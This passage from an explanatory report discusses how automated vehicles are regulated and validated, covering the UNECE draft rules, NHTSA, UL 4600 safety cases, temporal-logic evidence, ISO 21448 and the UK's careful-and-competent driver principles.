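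The manufacturer must produce most of this evidence and show that its test methods are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that vehicles must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the draft set no single performance threshold, and authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

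In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the draft rules relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the management system, the safety case and in-service reports (GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers can therefore offer temporal-logic results as evidence, but they have no official formula to meet. This makes the guidance on acceptable evidence important, and it was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

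Reports differ on when the rules take effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation. Under the provision quoted in the United Nations notification (2026), the regulation doesn't bind a country that objects.

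In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, can order a recall if they don't. In September 2025, NHTSA announced three rulemakings to adapt standards written for cars with a human driver. They cover equipment (gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and lamps) rather than how the car drives. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving.

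California has its own permit system, which it revised in April 2026. It issues permits in stages, for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. It must also include the reasons why that evidence is good enough for the claim.

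UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor should address. The developer has to cover a long list of topics, and an independent assessor checks the result, but the standard prescribes no particular tests or pass mark. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold after release. A runtime monitor could supply one such indicator by counting how often the vehicle breaks its safe-distance formula.

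A temporal-logic result would enter the safety case as evidence for one of the narrower claims. Suppose a manufacturer claims, with 95% confidence, that its car avoids a collision in more than 99% of the cut-ins covered by the European rule. Its evidence is 299 simulated cut-ins, all of which satisfied the formula. The argument also has to establish that

- the formula means the same as the rule;
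- the 299 cut-ins are independent draws from the traffic that the car will meet;
- each run contained a cut-in to which the rule applies, so that none passed vacuously;
- each run passed by more than the simulator's error;
- the car on sale has the same software as the car in the simulator.

The verdicts on the 299 runs don't establish any of these points, so each needs its own evidence. Even a sound argument would support only a small part of the overall claim. If the car meets one such cut-in an hour, crashes in 1% of them, and one crash in a hundred kills somebody, cut-ins alone would cause a death every 10,000 hours, a thousand times the rate in the European footnote.

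A counterexample is easier to use. The manufacturer must correct the fault, exclude the conditions in which it occurred from the car's operational design domain, or argue that the failure is rare or mild enough to accept.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who compiled its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assessor who runs a falsifier independently of the manufacturer can partly correct for this bias, because the falsifier searches for evidence against the claim that the system is safe.

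### Hazards that nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a white lorry as sky. The standard divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Known hazardous scenarios require a change to the design or a limit on its use. Unknown ones are harder to address because the developer can't write a requirement or a test for a situation nobody has imagined.

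Under the standard, developers look for such scenarios through long drives, randomised tests and analysis until the remaining risk is acceptably low. Falsification can be part of this search. If it reveals that the car crashes when three boxes are arranged in a particular way, that scenario becomes known. Once the developer corrects the fault, the scenario is no longer hazardous, and the search continues.

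Testers can use the number of kinds of hazardous scenario that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next journey will bring a kind they haven't seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If 12 kinds each occurred once in 10,000 journeys, the chance is about 12/10,000, or one in 830. The estimate assumes that future journeys resemble past ones, and somebody has to decide when two scenarios are of the same kind. It doesn't show how dangerous the next new kind would be.

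The 2022 EU regulation lists an earlier version of ISO 21448 among the standards in which assessors must be competent. The regulation's definition of "operational safety" covers much the same hazards as ISO 21448, including missed detections and the effects of fog.

### Can a formula describe a careful and competent driver?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for principles to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten. The minister would apply them to evidence from simulation, track tests and real traffic when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on British roads. The draft states all ten in ordinary prose, and the table shows how a tester might translate some of their wording. The numbers in the table are invented except where noted.

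| Wording in the draft | Possible formula | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with speed limits | *always (speed ≤ limit)* | Little, if the log contains the correct limit |
| Drive "smoothly" | *always (acceleration ≤ 2.4 m/s²)*, the EU limit for standing passengers | Emergencies in which harder braking is right |
| "Maintain safe margins" in bad weather | *always (gap > d_safe)*, with weaker braking on wet roads | How slippery the road really is |
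| Respond to hazards "proactively" | *always (if a pedestrian is within 1 m of the road then eventually(0..2) (speed ≤ 8 m/s))* | Which pedestrians are likely to step out |
| Behave in a way others understand | *always (if a lane change begins then the indicator was on throughout the last 3 s)* | Whether other people understood |
| Avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group | None for a single run | Crash rates for each group across the fleet |

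The pedestrian formula is the clearest example of the difficulty because it requires the same driving around a child chasing a ball as around an adult reading a timetable at a bus stop. A careful driver slows down for the child but may not slow down for the adult. A tester could add conditions for children and for balls, but a careful driver also responds to situations missing from any such list.

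The standard as a whole also compares the car with a hypothetical human driver. To compute this comparison, a tester could define a model driver and require the car to avoid every crash that the model driver would avoid. The result then depends on the model. If the reaction time in the European cut-in rule were 0.75 seconds, a plausible value for an alert human, the threshold in the motorway example would rise from 1.08 to 1.73 seconds. A car that hits a vehicle cutting in 15 m ahead would then break the European rule but do no worse than the model driver.

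The British government intends to judge automated vehicles by their behaviour, and its driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework for this purpose. The Dutch approval authority, which is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter a training programme for driving examiners. Examiners can recognise good driving even though nobody has managed to define it, but they can assess only the runs they watch.

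The UK government decided against a numerical target. It expects British trials to be too small for statistically significant conclusions, and crash statistics would arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. It also left explainability out of the principles, saying other parts of the framework would deal with it better. The government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) set 9 September 2026 as the closing date for responses.

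### Is the public road now part of the laboratory?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's 2022 regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles behave. In his account, Europe has responded to opaque driving systems by limiting where they may operate, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and relying more on road tests and surveillance after sale. This last response removes the boundary between testing and use, because the public become subjects of an experiment as regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market.

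The regulation allows a manufacturer to depart from the prescribed scenario parameters if it justifies its own assumptions. The manufacturer must support the validity of those assumptions with in-service monitoring data, which come from vehicles already on the road.

Any procedure would still leave some uncertainty, however. Nobody can drive 30 million hours on a test track, and a simulator would have to be accurate about situations its developers haven't foreseen. The practical choice is how many people to expose, under what conditions, and what to do after a bad result. Approval limits exposure more than Eriksson's image of a laboratory might suggest, because it caps registrations and restricts where vehicles may operate.

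The British government argues for deploying vehicles before this uncertainty is gone. It says a standard above "careful and competent" would delay vehicles that it expects to prevent injuries, and cites Waymo's low crash rates in support. It also notes that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. That figure is weaker support than it seems, because a car that avoids human errors can make others, as the government acknowledges. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports the argument that international rules prevent inconsistent national approaches and give manufacturers clarity.

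Society already accepts new human drivers after a short test, and they also learn on public roads, which is a further argument for allowing driverless cars to do the same. But a software fault can affect every car in the fleet on the same day, while a new driver's bad habit affects only one car. Pedestrians also can't choose which cars they meet, even though passengers can decline to ride in a driverless one.

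Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the new UN rules but calls them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework", not a definitive validation of the technology, in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

The case for early deployment depends on whether regulators learn quickly from what happens on the road. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) argues that Europe's systems for transparency and investigation haven't kept up with vehicle software. Avenoso is writing about cars with a human driver in charge, but driverless cars would need those systems even more.

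The recorder that the EU regulation requires links each recorded event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, to the software version in use, so an investigator can separate the records of different versions. But for each event it stores mainly the type, reason, position and time, and the time need only be accurate to within a second. An authority would need the manufacturer's more detailed logs to evaluate the cut-in formula, because the formula requires distances and depends on tenths of a second.
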